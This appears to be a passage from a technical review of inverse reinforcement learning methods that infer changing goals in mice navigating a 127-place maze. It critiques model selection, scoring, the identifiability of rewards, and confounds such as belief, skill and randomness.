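Most of the animal studies fit a model for each of several values of K and choose one afterward, which takes less computation. Held-out log-likelihood is the most direct criterion, since a mode that captures only noise in the training data shouldn't help predict new runs.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the training data and charges for parameters instead:

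BIC = p · log n − 2 · log L

Here p is the number of free parameters, n is the number of decisions, L is the likelihood, and a lower BIC is better. In the maze with 127 places and four actions, each mode has three free reward differences per place, or 381 in total. An extra mode therefore lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 0.4 per decision when there are 4,000 decisions, or about 0.02 when there are 95,200. As a result, BIC tends to choose more modes as the dataset grows, even if the animals behave the same way. Its derivation also assumes that the data determine every parameter, which is false when a mode is redundant.

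Penalties on rapid switching, like the two in PRISM, discourage the short segments that extra modes often produce. They can leave a mode nearly unused, but they don't determine K, and the researcher must also set their strength. A penalty strong enough to remove spurious switches can also remove a real goal that lasts only a few steps.

The remaining criterion is whether a person can name the modes. Zhu and colleagues defend setting the number of modes by hand because it lets researchers choose how finely to divide an animal's intentions. In a task where mice chose between two spouts, both two and three modes were reasonable according to BIC, and they picked three because it was easier to interpret biologically. Interpretability is a sensible basis for choosing a summary, but it's weak evidence of how many goals the animal has, since researchers will tend to stop at the number they already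 expected.

### PRISM's curve

Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM with one to six modes to 238 runs of 500 steps by mice in the maze, and to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. These are the held-out log-likelihoods:

| K | Mouse maze | Gain from the last mode | Robot arm | Gain from the last mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.87 | | −2.52 | |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.11 | −1.81 | 0.71 |
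| 3 | −0.65 | 0.11 | −1.43 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.06 | −1.17 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.04 | −0.97 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.02 | −0.82 | 0.15 |

For the maze, they report three modes: water, home and exploration. They justify this number by citing a plateau that begins at K = 4, the two obvious events in the task (visiting the water and returning home), and the comparison with SWIRL, whose main results also use three modes. But the table has no plateau. The gains shrink after the third mode, but the next three modes together add 0.12, slightly more than the third did. Because they chose K = 3 partly to match SWIRL, the two methods' agreement on three modes isn't independent evidence that mice have three goals.

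BIC would also favor more than three modes. If the scores are natural logarithms per decision, the penalty for each new mode is between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on whether the parameter count includes the recurrent network's extra weights. The fourth and fifth modes improve the training score by 0.056 and 0.044, more than the penalty. The sixth improves it by 0.025, which is borderline.

On the robot data, Sheng and colleagues chose four modes, which they named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became very short, and the new modes captured brief adjustments of the gripper. These adjustments are real and help predict the next action, so modeling them raises the held-out score whether they are goals or only movements that serve a goal.

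The rise from one mode to two in the maze is somewhat informative. PRISM's single-mode model can already match how often the mice take each action at each place, so a second mode can improve genuine predictions only if the choice at a place depends on something else, such as what the mouse did earlier or which mouse it is. A change of goal would produce this dependence, but so would a reluctance to turn back, because place alone doesn't show which way the mouse was traveling. Some of the gain could also come from the network's access to the action it is supposed to predict, since extra modes make that access easier to exploit.

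A curve can keep rising even when the agent has fewer goals than the model has modes. Take the mouse whose interest gradually shifts from water to home, so that its probability of going left falls through 0.90, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10, with equal time at each stage. Suppose a switching model knows which mode is active at every step and groups the five stages as well as possible. Its scores in bits per decision, with unlimited data, would be:

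| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −1.00 | −0.78 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.71 |

There are only two goals here, but each extra mode improves prediction because it approximates the drift more finely. With more stages, the curve would keep rising for longer, by smaller and smaller amounts. Differences between mice could have a similar effect. If runs from the same mouse are in both the training and test data, a mode that captures that mouse's habits helps predict its held-out runs.

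One can calibrate such a curve by generating artificial runs from the fitted three-mode model, then fitting models with one to six modes to those runs. If the artificial curve levels off at three modes while the real one keeps rising, the mice are doing something that three fixed rewards and the fitted switching rule don't capture. If both keep rising, the extra gains come at least partly from the fitting or scoring procedure.

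## What the experiments on mice found

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues built the maze with 127 places for *Mice in a Labyrinth Show Rapid Learning, Sudden Insight, and Efficient Exploration* (2021), and most of the evidence about changing rewards in animals comes from that single experiment. The maze branches like a tree, so a mouse that starts at the entrance passes six forks before it reaches one of 64 dead ends. Two cohorts of ten mice moved around it freely, in the dark, for seven hours. The researchers had restricted the first cohort's water, and a port at one dead end gave these mice a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The second cohort wasn't thirsty and had no port.

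### Short trips and whole nights

Researchers have prepared this recording in three different ways, which affects what kind of goal change they could find.

Ashwood and colleagues kept only short trips that resembled each other, 200 from the thirsty cohort and 207 from the other. This selection also happened to remove each mouse's first 25 or so trips, when it was still learning the maze. A trip lasts about 20 steps of one second each. Zhu and colleagues used the same trips to compare their switching method directly with the drift model.

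In *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jha, Geadah and Pillow instead used all but the first 20 minutes of each thirsty mouse's night, an average of 15,000 seconds per mouse. They fitted a separate model to each mouse. The 4,000 seconds of selected trips from the same cohort amount to less than 3 percent of the total for all the mice.

Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty cohort's recording into 238 runs of 500 steps without selecting similar ones, and Sheng and colleagues used the same approach. Each step appears to be a move between places rather than a second of time, since Ke and colleagues list no action for staying put.

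### To the water and back

In the thirsty mice's short trips, Ashwood and colleagues found one goal map with a large reward at the water port and another with a large reward at home. A third map only repeated the water map. The weight on the water map starts high and then falls while the weight on the home map rises, and home becomes more rewarding than the port after about six seconds.

The timing suggests a simpler explanation for this than satiation and fatigue, which Ashwood and colleagues propose. The trips begin at the entrance, six moves from the port, so a mouse that makes one move per second arrives at about the moment the two rewards cross. After the mouse drinks, the port gives no more water for 90 seconds, which is longer than the whole trip, so even a thirsty mouse has good reason to leave. The model's state includes the mouse's location but not whether the port is ready, so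 the model can't distinguish a mouse that leaves because the port is empty from one that no longer wants water.

Zhu and colleagues fitted two modes to these trips and called them "thirsty" and "tired". The thirsty policy leads along the shortest path to the port, and the tired policy leads back to the entrance and stays there. The probability of the thirsty mode, averaged over all trips, starts high and gradually falls. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mice return once they have had enough water, but a mouse can get at most one drink in 20 seconds.

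The second cohort serves as a control. Ashwood and colleagues found that the place where the port would have been was worth about as much to these mice as the average place in the maze, so the drift model doesn't infer a water reward where there is no water. It again found a home map, along with what they call an "explore" map, which has rewards at many places, a very low reward at home, and a very high one at a place near home. A positive weight on this map makes the mouse leave home and enter the maze. This is consistent with curiosity, but also with wanting to be away from home.

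Zhu and colleagues also found an "exploring" mode in the second cohort, but according to their fitted transition probabilities, it is more likely to end at the next step than to continue. It therefore lasts less than two steps on average, or under two seconds, which is very short for exploring a maze with 127 places. The model may have assigned some choices to this mode because the "tired" reward explains them badly.

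### Three modes, but not the same three

Jha and colleagues wanted a method that works for a single animal, because the drift model needs to pool over a hundred trips. In their method, discrete dynamical inverse reinforcement learning, each mode has a fixed reward map, and the animal switches between modes according to a Markov chain. The method resembles hierarchical inverse Q-learning but adds two priors, one favoring staying in the current mode and one favoring similar rewards at neighboring places. On a simulated 5 × 5 grid, it recovered two reward maps and the switching probabilities from one run of 5,000 steps.

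For the real mice, the held-out score typically leveled off at about three modes. All ten mice had a water-seeking mode and spent about 30 to 40 percent of the time in it, apparently including time at the port itself. The other two modes favored different parts of the maze. In one example mouse, the chance of staying in a mode from one second to the next was between 0.93 and 0.95, so a mode lasted 14 to 20 seconds on average.

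Jha and colleagues divide the mice into two groups of five. One group used all three modes about equally, while the other rarely used the third. For some of these mice, the third mode favored the maze's junctions, and the researchers suggest that a mouse in this mode is deciding where to go next. The division is tentative because ten mice are few and the researchers don't test whether two groups describe the mice better than a continuous range would.

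Ke and colleagues also settled on three modes, but theirs were water, home and exploration. With a fourth mode, SWIRL mainly split exploration in two. The segments matched events in the maze well, even though the algorithm had no information about where the port and home were. Visits to the port consistently came near the end of a water segment, and visits to home typically came at the end of a home segment. The variants that depended less on place or history switched modes more often and produced water segments with no visit to the port.

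| Analysis | Data from the thirsty cohort | Rewards | What they favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 selected trips | 2, mixed | Water, home |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same trips | 2 | Water, home |
| Jha and colleagues | Each mouse's night, fitted separately | 3 per mouse | Water, two patterns of exploration |
| Ke and colleagues | 238 runs of 500 steps | 3 | Water, home, exploration |
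| Sheng and colleagues | The same runs | 3 | Water, home, exploration |

Every analysis finds a reward for water. The analyses of longer recordings agree on three modes but not on what all of them are, since Jha and colleagues report no home mode in the same ten mice. This difference must come from the data preparation or the models. For example, a model fitted to one mouse can have exploration modes specific to the places that mouse prefers, while a shared model needs modes that work for all ten.

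SWIRL's rewards also depend on the previous place, which should let the model represent a port that gives water only once per visit. But in the water mode, being at the port has a high reward whether or not the mouse was already there. The expected pattern appears in the exploration mode, where, on a scale from 0 to 1, arriving at the port has a reward of 0.7, staying there 0.4, and leaving 1.0. One possible reason is that the model switches modes when the mouse drinks, so the exploration mode's rewards have to account for the mouse leaving the port.

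Ke and colleagues conclude that mice take at least two places into account when choosing where to go. The result with a window of two places doesn't show this, because the policy still depends only on the current place. Their stronger evidence is that windows of three and four places predicted held-out choices even better. With those windows, the policy also depends on earlier places, and even one earlier place reveals which way the mouse was traveling. The longer windows hardly changed the inferred segments.

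### Does PRISM really predict better?

Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per decision, the typical recorded action had a probability of 52 percent under PRISM and 48 percent under SWIRL. The gap is small, so how they computed the scores matters.

Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's test score from the forward sweep, so the model predicts each action using only what came before it. The PRISM paper confirms that the network's input in the maze includes the current action, but gives no formula for the test score. If that score uses the network's output in the usual way, PRISM's −0.65 partly measures how well the model explains actions it has already seen.

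A small effect of this kind would be enough to produce the gap. At the junction from before, suppose that everything up to now makes the probability of the "water" mode 0.80. An honest model predicts left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and right with probability 0.26. Now let the recorded action shift the network's output slightly, to 0.85 if the mouse went left and 0.75 if it went right:

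| | Score for a left turn | Score for a right turn | Sum | Average log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the current action | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 | −0.57 |
| With the current action | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.08 | −0.50 |

The score rises by nearly 0.08, about as much as PRISM's lead over SWIRL, although the model has learned nothing new about the mouse. The effect would be smaller at places where the modes favor similar actions.

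The similar score of the version that used only the previous observation is some evidence that the problem is limited. Sheng and colleagues' test of a transformer, another kind of neural network, is further evidence. Its input also included the current action, but with three modes it scored −0.87, the same as PRISM with only one, so access to the current action doesn't automatically raise the score.

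The published comparison doesn't establish that PRISM predicts better than SWIRL, though it may well do so. The simplest check would be to give the network each of the four possible actions in turn and see whether the resulting probabilities sum to 1. If they don't, they aren't predictions. Retraining PRISM without the current action as an input and publishing that score would settle the question.

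### Do the goals change in steps?

In the maze experiment, Zhu and colleagues' switching method predicted held-out choices better than the drift model did in both cohorts. They infer that a step function may describe changes in intention better than a smooth one.

The main problem with this comparison is that the two methods also solve for the reward differently. In the gridworld simulation, the switching method performed better even with a single reward, so part of the gap between the methods in the maze probably also comes from the solver or from the added flexibility of letting rewards depend on the action.

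Zhu and colleagues compared BIC to check whether the extra parameters explained their result. Their method had the lower BIC whenever both models had more than one reward, which suggests that its advantage isn't only overfitting. But BIC doesn't correct for the quality of the solver, or for the drift model having to use the same time course for every trip.

Comparing versions of the switching method with different numbers of modes is more informative, because they all use the same solver. In the thirsty cohort, adding modes improved predictions considerably, but this doesn't show that the goal changes abruptly. A second mode can help just by separating the way to the port from the way back, which pass the same forks in opposite directions. Smoothly changing weights could also separate them, if each trip had its own time course.

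The shape of the fitted curves doesn't help either. Zhu and colleagues' average probability of the thirsty mode falls gradually, like the drift model's weight on water, because it averages trips that turn around at different times. Jha and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the drift model, write that the drift model's rewards in the maze showed discrete switches even though the model treats them as continuous. But the selected trips have similar time courses, so many mice probably reach the port at about the same second. A sharp change at that point would be expected even if their thirst changed slowly.

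Zhu and colleagues also cite *Mice Alternate Between Discrete Strategies During Perceptual Decision-Making* (Ashwood et al., 2022). It provides evidence that mice can behave in discrete modes, but in its task the mice made separate judgments about a stimulus instead of traveling through a maze.

Jha and Pillow helped develop the drift model and then built a switching one. Ke and two of his coauthors on SWIRL moved the other way, from a switching model to the motif method. In the paper on that method, Wang and colleagues argue that discrete labels impose artificial boundaries on behavior that changes continuously. Their main examples are movements, such as a mouse grooming while turning. They still describe a mouse in a maze as switching among strategies.

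These views are compatible if they concern different timescales. A mouse may turn around abruptly at the port, yet set out for water less and less often as its thirst declines over several hours. Jha and colleagues could check this because they fitted their model to whole nights of data, but they report only the overall share of time in each mode.

A fair test on the maze data should use the same solver and kind of reward for both models, and should align trips by when the mouse reaches the port instead of when it enters the maze. None of the five analyses aligns trips this way. So far, the maze data strongly support a change in behavior within a trip, but provide little evidence about whether the underlying reward jumps or drifts.

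### Two water spouts

Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to a task with a known correct answer. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts over 64 sessions, averaging about 87 trials each. Only one spout gave water at a time. The water switched to the other spout after at least 20 trials, once the mouse had chosen correctly on 75 percent of the last 15.

The model found three modes:

| Mode | After a reward | After an error | Correct choices |
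| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Chooses at random | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

Overall, the mice chose correctly 74 percent of the time. The higher rate in the exploitation mode is weak evidence that the mode is real, because it follows largely from how the algorithm assigns the labels. The algorithm labels a trial "exploitation" partly because the mouse stayed after a reward or switched after an error. Because the spouts are reliable, following this rule gives the correct choice except when the rewarded spout has just changed.

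Another result is less circular because it compares different trials. When the probability of exploitation was high in the five trials before a change of spout, the probability of exploration tended to be high in the five trials after it. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as deliberate exploration by mice that understood the task. The result at least suggests that exploration differs from disengagement, even though both lead to many errors.

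However, the mouse presumably wants water in all three modes, and its strategy, its attention or its belief about which spout works may be changing instead. The method describes each strategy with a separate reward because it allows only the reward to change.

### Free movement and dopamine

Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena, with no water port or other explicit reward. The recordings, which Markowitz and colleagues published in 2023, include dopamine measurements from the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. Researchers can therefore compare the inferred rewards with dopamine as well as with behavior.

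An earlier algorithm had already divided the behavior into "syllables", such as grooming, sniffing or running. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most frequent syllables and merged consecutive repeats, which gave them 159 trajectories of 300 steps. The state is the current syllable, and the action is the choice of the next one. The best version of SWIRL had five modes, and its rewards correlated with average dopamine levels as follows:

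| Mode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with dopamine | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

All five correlations are positive, which is encouraging because the model had no access to the dopamine data. But even for the highest, a straight-line fit accounts for only 23 percent of the variation, and mode 2 shows essentially no relationship. Ke and colleagues claim only that dopamine partly reflects reward in modes 1 and 4.

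Ke and colleagues didn't compare their model with one that has no rewards. In this dataset, the inferred reward for a transition probably depends heavily on how often the mouse makes that transition. If dopamine is also higher around common transitions, it would correlate with the inferred reward even if the mouse wasn't pursuing any goal. They could test this by correlating dopamine with the transition frequencies in each mode. The inferred rewards would be more convincing if they correlated with dopamine more strongly than the frequencies did.

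SWIRL also predicted held-out syllables better than two hidden Markov models without rewards, and Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that learning rewards helps. But a reward with a free value for every state and action doesn't restrict how a mouse in a given mode can behave, so the better score more likely comes from differences in how the researchers fitted the models.

The single-reward baseline is also weak. It scored −2.206, while guessing at random among nine syllables would score log(1/9) = −2.197, assuming the scores are natural logarithms per step. Doing better than this baseline is therefore weak evidence for several reward functions.

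Modes that reward pausing become more common later in the session, which matches earlier observations that the mice gradually slow down. History-dependent rewards made prediction worse, and Ke and colleagues conclude that the behavior doesn't depend on a longer history. But they also note that merging repeated syllables makes the time between steps irregular, which could hide such a dependence.

### Checking a goal that nobody knows

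Researchers can't compare the reward inferred for a real mouse with the true one, as they can in a simulation, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Jha and colleagues call the water-seeking map a crucial validation of their approach. A method that failed to find a water reward in thirsty mice would be clearly wrong, but this check is easy to pass. Thirsty mice go to the port often, so a simple count of visits would also identify the port. The agreement between segments and events is similarly easy to achieve. The algorithm labels a path as water-seeking because it leads to the port, so such segments will tend to end there.

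The control cohort is better evidence because the water reward disappears under different conditions. But the cohorts differ in thirst and in whether the maze contains a port. Researchers could measure the effect of thirst separately by giving a port to mice that aren't thirsty. A good method should then find a lower reward for water, without large changes in the rewards for home or exploration.

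Changing the maze would test the inferred reward more directly. If a researcher blocked the usual route to the port and opened another, the model should predict that a mouse in the water mode will take the new route. To predict this, the model needs a reward attached to the port itself. If the reward has a free value for every place and action, the model can represent the old habit as a series of rewards along the corridor, and its prediction will fail when the corridor is blocked.

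The existing recordings allow an easier test. If the water mode reflects thirst, its probability should depend on how long ago the mouse last drank, even among mice at the same place that came from the same direction. If it reflects only the direction of travel, the time since the last drink should do little to help predict it.

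## What behavior can and cannot reveal about a changing reward

Without further assumptions, a reward isn't identifiable from behavior, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind wouldn't determine it. Letting the reward change over time makes the problem worse. Rewards that produce the same behavior in one maze can produce different behavior in another, so changing the maze is a good test of an inferred reward. More recordings from the original maze can't distinguish between such rewards.

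### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a researcher knows a mouse's Boltzmann policy exactly, along with the layout of the maze and the discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every fixed reward that fits. Pick any number v(s) for each place s. Then this reward produces exactly the observed policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) + v(s), summed over the possible next places s′

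The numbers v(s) are the soft values of the places, and the formula is the earlier policy formula, log π = Q − V, solved for the reward. Behavior determines the first term but gives no information about v. In the maze with 127 places and four actions, there are 508 rewards to find, but the policy contains only 381 independent probabilities. The missing 127 numbers are the values v(s), one for each place.

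At the junction, the mouse goes left with probability 0.9. Two different rewards fit this behavior perfectly. In the first, reaching the water is worth 2.44 and the turn itself is worth nothing. In the second, the mouse likes turning left, which is worth 2.2, and the water is worth nothing. If an experimenter swapped the corridors, so that the left one led home and the right one led to the water, the mouse would go left with probability 0.1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimation method can distinguish the two rewards using the original recordings, because the recordings have the same distribution under both.

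Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity. If the reward depends only on where the mouse is, it can't include a liking for left turns. Cao and colleagues give a condition under which one policy then determines the reward up to a constant. When each action has only one possible result, the condition is that a chain of links connects every pair of places, where two places are linked if the mouse can choose between them at some point. A connected maze where the mouse can always stay put meets this condition, because the mouse can choose between each place and its neighbors.

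If the mouse cannot stay where it is, even this restriction may not be enough. In a branching maze where the mouse has to move at every step, it alternates between places at an even and an odd distance from home. Adding 1 to the reward at every place an even distance from home would not change the mouse's choices, because they don't affect when it is at such a place.

### The same freedom at every step

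A changing reward has this ambiguity at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay use the following result in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. For any function ν, this reward explains the policy π_t:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ · E[ν_t+1(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Here π_t(a | s) is the probability of taking action a at place s at time t, and r_t is the reward at that time. ν_t(s) is the soft value of being at s from time t onward. E[ν_t+1(s′)] is the expected soft value at the next place, s′, and γ discounts it. There is nothing left to gain after the last step, T, so ν_T is zero everywhere. The other values of ν are free, which leaves 63,500 undetermined numbers for a 500-step run in the maze.

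*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that the only other ambiguity is in situations that never occur in the data, where the reward can take any value.

This freedom makes it hard to tell whether a reward changes at all. Suppose the water is two steps down the left corridor and worth 2.7. With plenty of time, the mouse goes left with probability 0.9. With only one step remaining, it can't reach the water and goes either way with equal probability. A constant reward for water explains both choices, but so does a reward of 2.2 for turning left that disappears just before the end. Setting the later values of ν to zero gives this second reward.

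If the researcher knows that the reward is constant, the approaching deadline helps identify it. The mouse's last choice depends only on the immediate reward, while its earlier choices also depend on the future, so comparing these choices separates the two influences. Cao and colleagues show that a constant reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the final payoff is known and the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. On a 5 × 5 grid where moves always succeed and the agent starts in a corner where it can stay put, nine steps are enough. However, a method that attributes every change in policy to a change in reward can't use this evidence.

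### Assuming few switches

Shehab and colleagues first narrow the set by choosing rewards that change as few times as possible. Their algorithm takes the policy at every time step as given and works backward:

1. Start at the last step and find the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain.
2. Mark a switch where that stretch begins, and compute the value of every place at that moment.
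3. Treat those values as the payoff for reaching the end of the previous stretch, and repeat.

Each check is a system of linear equations. Shehab and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds the smallest possible number of switches and that its running time grows only polynomially with problem size, although problems of this type are usually hard to solve exactly. Extending each stretch as far as possible never adds switches, because a reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it.

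The proof also requires that the reward chosen for one stretch never restricts earlier stretches. The printed argument adjusts the reward only at the last moment of a stretch, which would itself be a switch. The claim is still true, because if the assumed value of each place s at the end of a stretch falls by ψ(s), adding γ · E[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s) to the reward at every step of that stretch compensates exactly and keeps the reward constant throughout the stretch.

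But this repair also shows that, under the assumption, we can learn when a reward changed without learning what it was. The rewards can be determined only if something fixes the values at the end of each stretch. A known deadline can do this if the last stretch is long enough to identify its reward. That reward then determines the values at the end of the stretch before it, and so on backward. A recording that ends only because the experimenter turned off the camera does not fix the final values.

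In the experiment, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps, and its reward switched five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found every switch. The researchers then estimated the policy from demonstrations and compared the inferred stretches with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random labels:

| Demonstrations | Switches found, out of 5 | Adjusted Rand index |
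| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm needs far more demonstrations than the 238 runs in the mouse data because it estimates a separate policy for every cell at every time step. With 200,000 demonstrations, each cell has an average of 8,000 actions per time step. At the confidence level the researchers chose, this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.14 in the log-probability of an action that the agent takes 20 percent of the time. With 8,000,000 demonstrations, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. The algorithm accepts any reward within these margins, so it misses small switches when data are scarce, but it didn't find more switches than there were.

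The test was demanding, since the smallest switch changed each reward by no more than 0.1. It should be easier to detect the change when a mouse abruptly stops wanting water. But like the drift model, the algorithm pools all the runs at each time step, so it has the same averaging problem if the runs switch at different times.

### Assuming few shared features

The other assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of a few features. Goal maps make the same assumption, but Shehab and colleagues don't fix the number of features in advance. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column per time step and look for the table with the lowest rank, which is the number of features needed to build all its columns. Minimizing rank directly is too hard, so they minimize a substitute called the nuclear norm. Unlike the algorithm for switches, this method has not been proven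 to find the smallest number of features in their problem.

The researchers tested the method on an agent with a home feature and a water feature, whose weights followed a random walk. The method recovered both features, while dynamic inverse reinforcement learning recovered noisier versions. The comparison was uneven because dynamic inverse reinforcement learning couldn't handle as many demonstrations and received far fewer. The researchers also used the true features to align the recovered ones before comparing them, because other combinations of the features would fit equally well, as with goal maps.

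A more useful test is whether the rewards still work in a changed environment. The researchers inferred rewards on an open grid, then computed the behavior these rewards imply on one grid with barriers and on another with "sticky" cells, where any action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The scores are log-likelihoods of the true agent's behavior, and higher is better:

| Source of the predictions | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
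| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with few features comes close to the true one in both cases. This is good evidence that the assumption selects a useful reward when it is correct, as it was here. The last row shows that copying the old behavior predicted better than inferring a single fixed reward on both grids, and better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning on the grid with barriers.

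Part of dynamic inverse reinforcement learning's disadvantage may come from its assumption that the agent does not know how its reward will change. The simulated agent did know, and planned for the changes.

### An agent that sees the change coming

The main switching and drift methods compute each policy as if the current reward would last forever. For example, Wang and colleagues' formula for recovering rewards values the next state using the current reward. This is reasonable if the agent can't predict the change, but many changes of goal are predictable, and people act ahead of them, as when they buy groceries before they are hungry.

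Suppose a mouse is at the water spout. Staying gives a reward of 1 now. Leaving gives no reward now, but it brings the mouse home at the next step, when its goal will have changed and being home will give a reward of 3. If we ignore discounting and anything that happens later, a mouse that foresees the change values staying at 1 and leaving at 3, so it leaves with probability e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88.

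The log-odds of leaving are 2. An observer who ignores the coming change and assumes that home gives a thirsty mouse no reward must attribute this to the immediate reward, and concludes that leaving is worth 2 more than staying now. It is actually worth 1 less, so the inferred preference has the wrong sign, and more data would only make the observer more confident in it.

The mouse doesn't have to be certain. If it expects the change with probability p, it values leaving at 3p:

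| Expected chance of the change | Probability of leaving | Inferred advantage of leaving now | True advantage of leaving now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | +2 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.27 | −1 | −1 |

The observer is right only in the last row, where the mouse doesn't expect any change. A driver who knows that a toll is often active may take it into account without knowing whether it is active today. Nguyen and colleagues' defense, that an agent can't plan around a toll it only sees on arrival, therefore isn't quite enough.

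A switching method that has already learned a "home" mode from other parts of the recording may instead explain the early departure by labeling that step "home". It would then place the switch too early, even if its reward for that mode is correct. If the mouse prepares gradually, the method may also add a third mode for the preparation, although the mouse has only two goals.

Shehab and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the agent knows all its future rewards. This is just as extreme, and their formula fails if the change surprises the agent. If the reward can take any value at every step, the quality of the fit can't show which assumption is right, because both can reproduce any policy exactly, using different rewards.

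An experiment could help show whether the mouse is planning for the change. On some trials, a light would come on a few seconds before the spout closes, and on others the spout would close without warning. If the mouse sets off for home when the light comes on, while water is still available, it is probably planning for the change. The researcher would have to check that the light hasn't become attractive or unpleasant in itself, for instance by varying the length of the warning.

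### Changes that aren't changes in reward

Behavior also depends on what the agent believes, how skilled it is and how random its choices are. If one of these changes but the model holds it constant, the inferred reward will change to account for it.

A change in belief can look like a change in reward. The mouse at the junction values water at 2.44 and goes left with probability 0.90 when it is sure the spout works. After finding the spout dry a few times, it thinks the chance of getting water is only 50 percent. The value of going left falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and the probability that the mouse goes left falls to 0.75. An observer who assumes the mouse still trusts the spout infers that the reward for water has fallen to 1.22. The reward is still 2.44, but the mouse's choices here depend only on the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it.

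An observer can mistake improving skill for a changing reward. Suppose a learner driver's dislike of hitting cones stays constant, but with practice the driver steers better and hits a cone on 10 percent of passes instead of 30 percent. The log-odds of avoiding the cone rise from 0.85 to 2.2, so an observer who treats every collision as a choice would infer that the driver now dislikes hitting cones 2.6 times as much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrator does often, even if it's a mistake.

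**Randomness.** If a tired mouse pays less attention and the log-odds of all its choices halve, its probability of going left at the junction falls from 0.90 to 0.75. As in the drift model, this looks like a loss of interest in water. Choices that have nothing to do with water can help distinguish the two, because inattention makes them less consistent too, while a loss of interest in water alone should leave them as consistent as before. But no set of choices can distinguish general inattention from an equal loss of interest in everything, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the randomness.

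### What extra data can separate

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the observer knows neither the agent's reward nor its beliefs. In the maze with 127 places and four actions, their formula gives 64,898 unknowns, most of them beliefs about where each action leads. The policy still provides only 381 numbers to determine them. Recovering the reward and beliefs therefore requires information from outside the recorded behavior, and recent work uses several kinds.

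If the reward is known, choices can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' serves then reveal how they think each serve direction affects their chances of winning. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) does the same for experiments where people judge which of two cages a sample came from. It treats the reward for a correct answer as known and infers from the choices how likely each person thought each cage was.

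Some randomness in the choices is useful. A person who always picks the more likely cage reveals only whether their belief is above or below 50 percent. If they make more mistakes when they are less sure, how often they err also reveals how strong the belief is.

An economist who wants to recover the reward instead often assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption does not determine v, so economists also assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. The remaining rewards then follow from the policy. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor reward is wrong, the model can still fit perfectly but give the wrong rewards.

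With a changing reward, the anchor (the reward value fixed by assumption) has to be right at every moment. If a researcher assumes that staying put is always worth zero to the mouse, but resting becomes more attractive as the mouse gets tired, the model can only represent this as a fall in the rewards for everything else. The mouse may then seem to be losing interest in water, home and exploration all at once.

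Another option is to observe the same person in tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews studies that use such tasks to estimate how random a person's choices are, or what they believe about the effects of their actions. In one study, researchers estimated people's driving skill using the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable. These estimates can help infer an unknown reward in another task. If skill or attention also changes over time, the tasks with known rewards need to be spread through the recording rather than done only at the start.

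Kim and colleagues use weaker information about skill. They assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep every reward that satisfies these limits for all demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators' behavior is varied enough, the set can shrink to rewards that make the behavior that is best under the true reward optimal, even though nobody demonstrated it. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets where likelihood methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own method comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. But a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and a learner's limit would have to change with practice.

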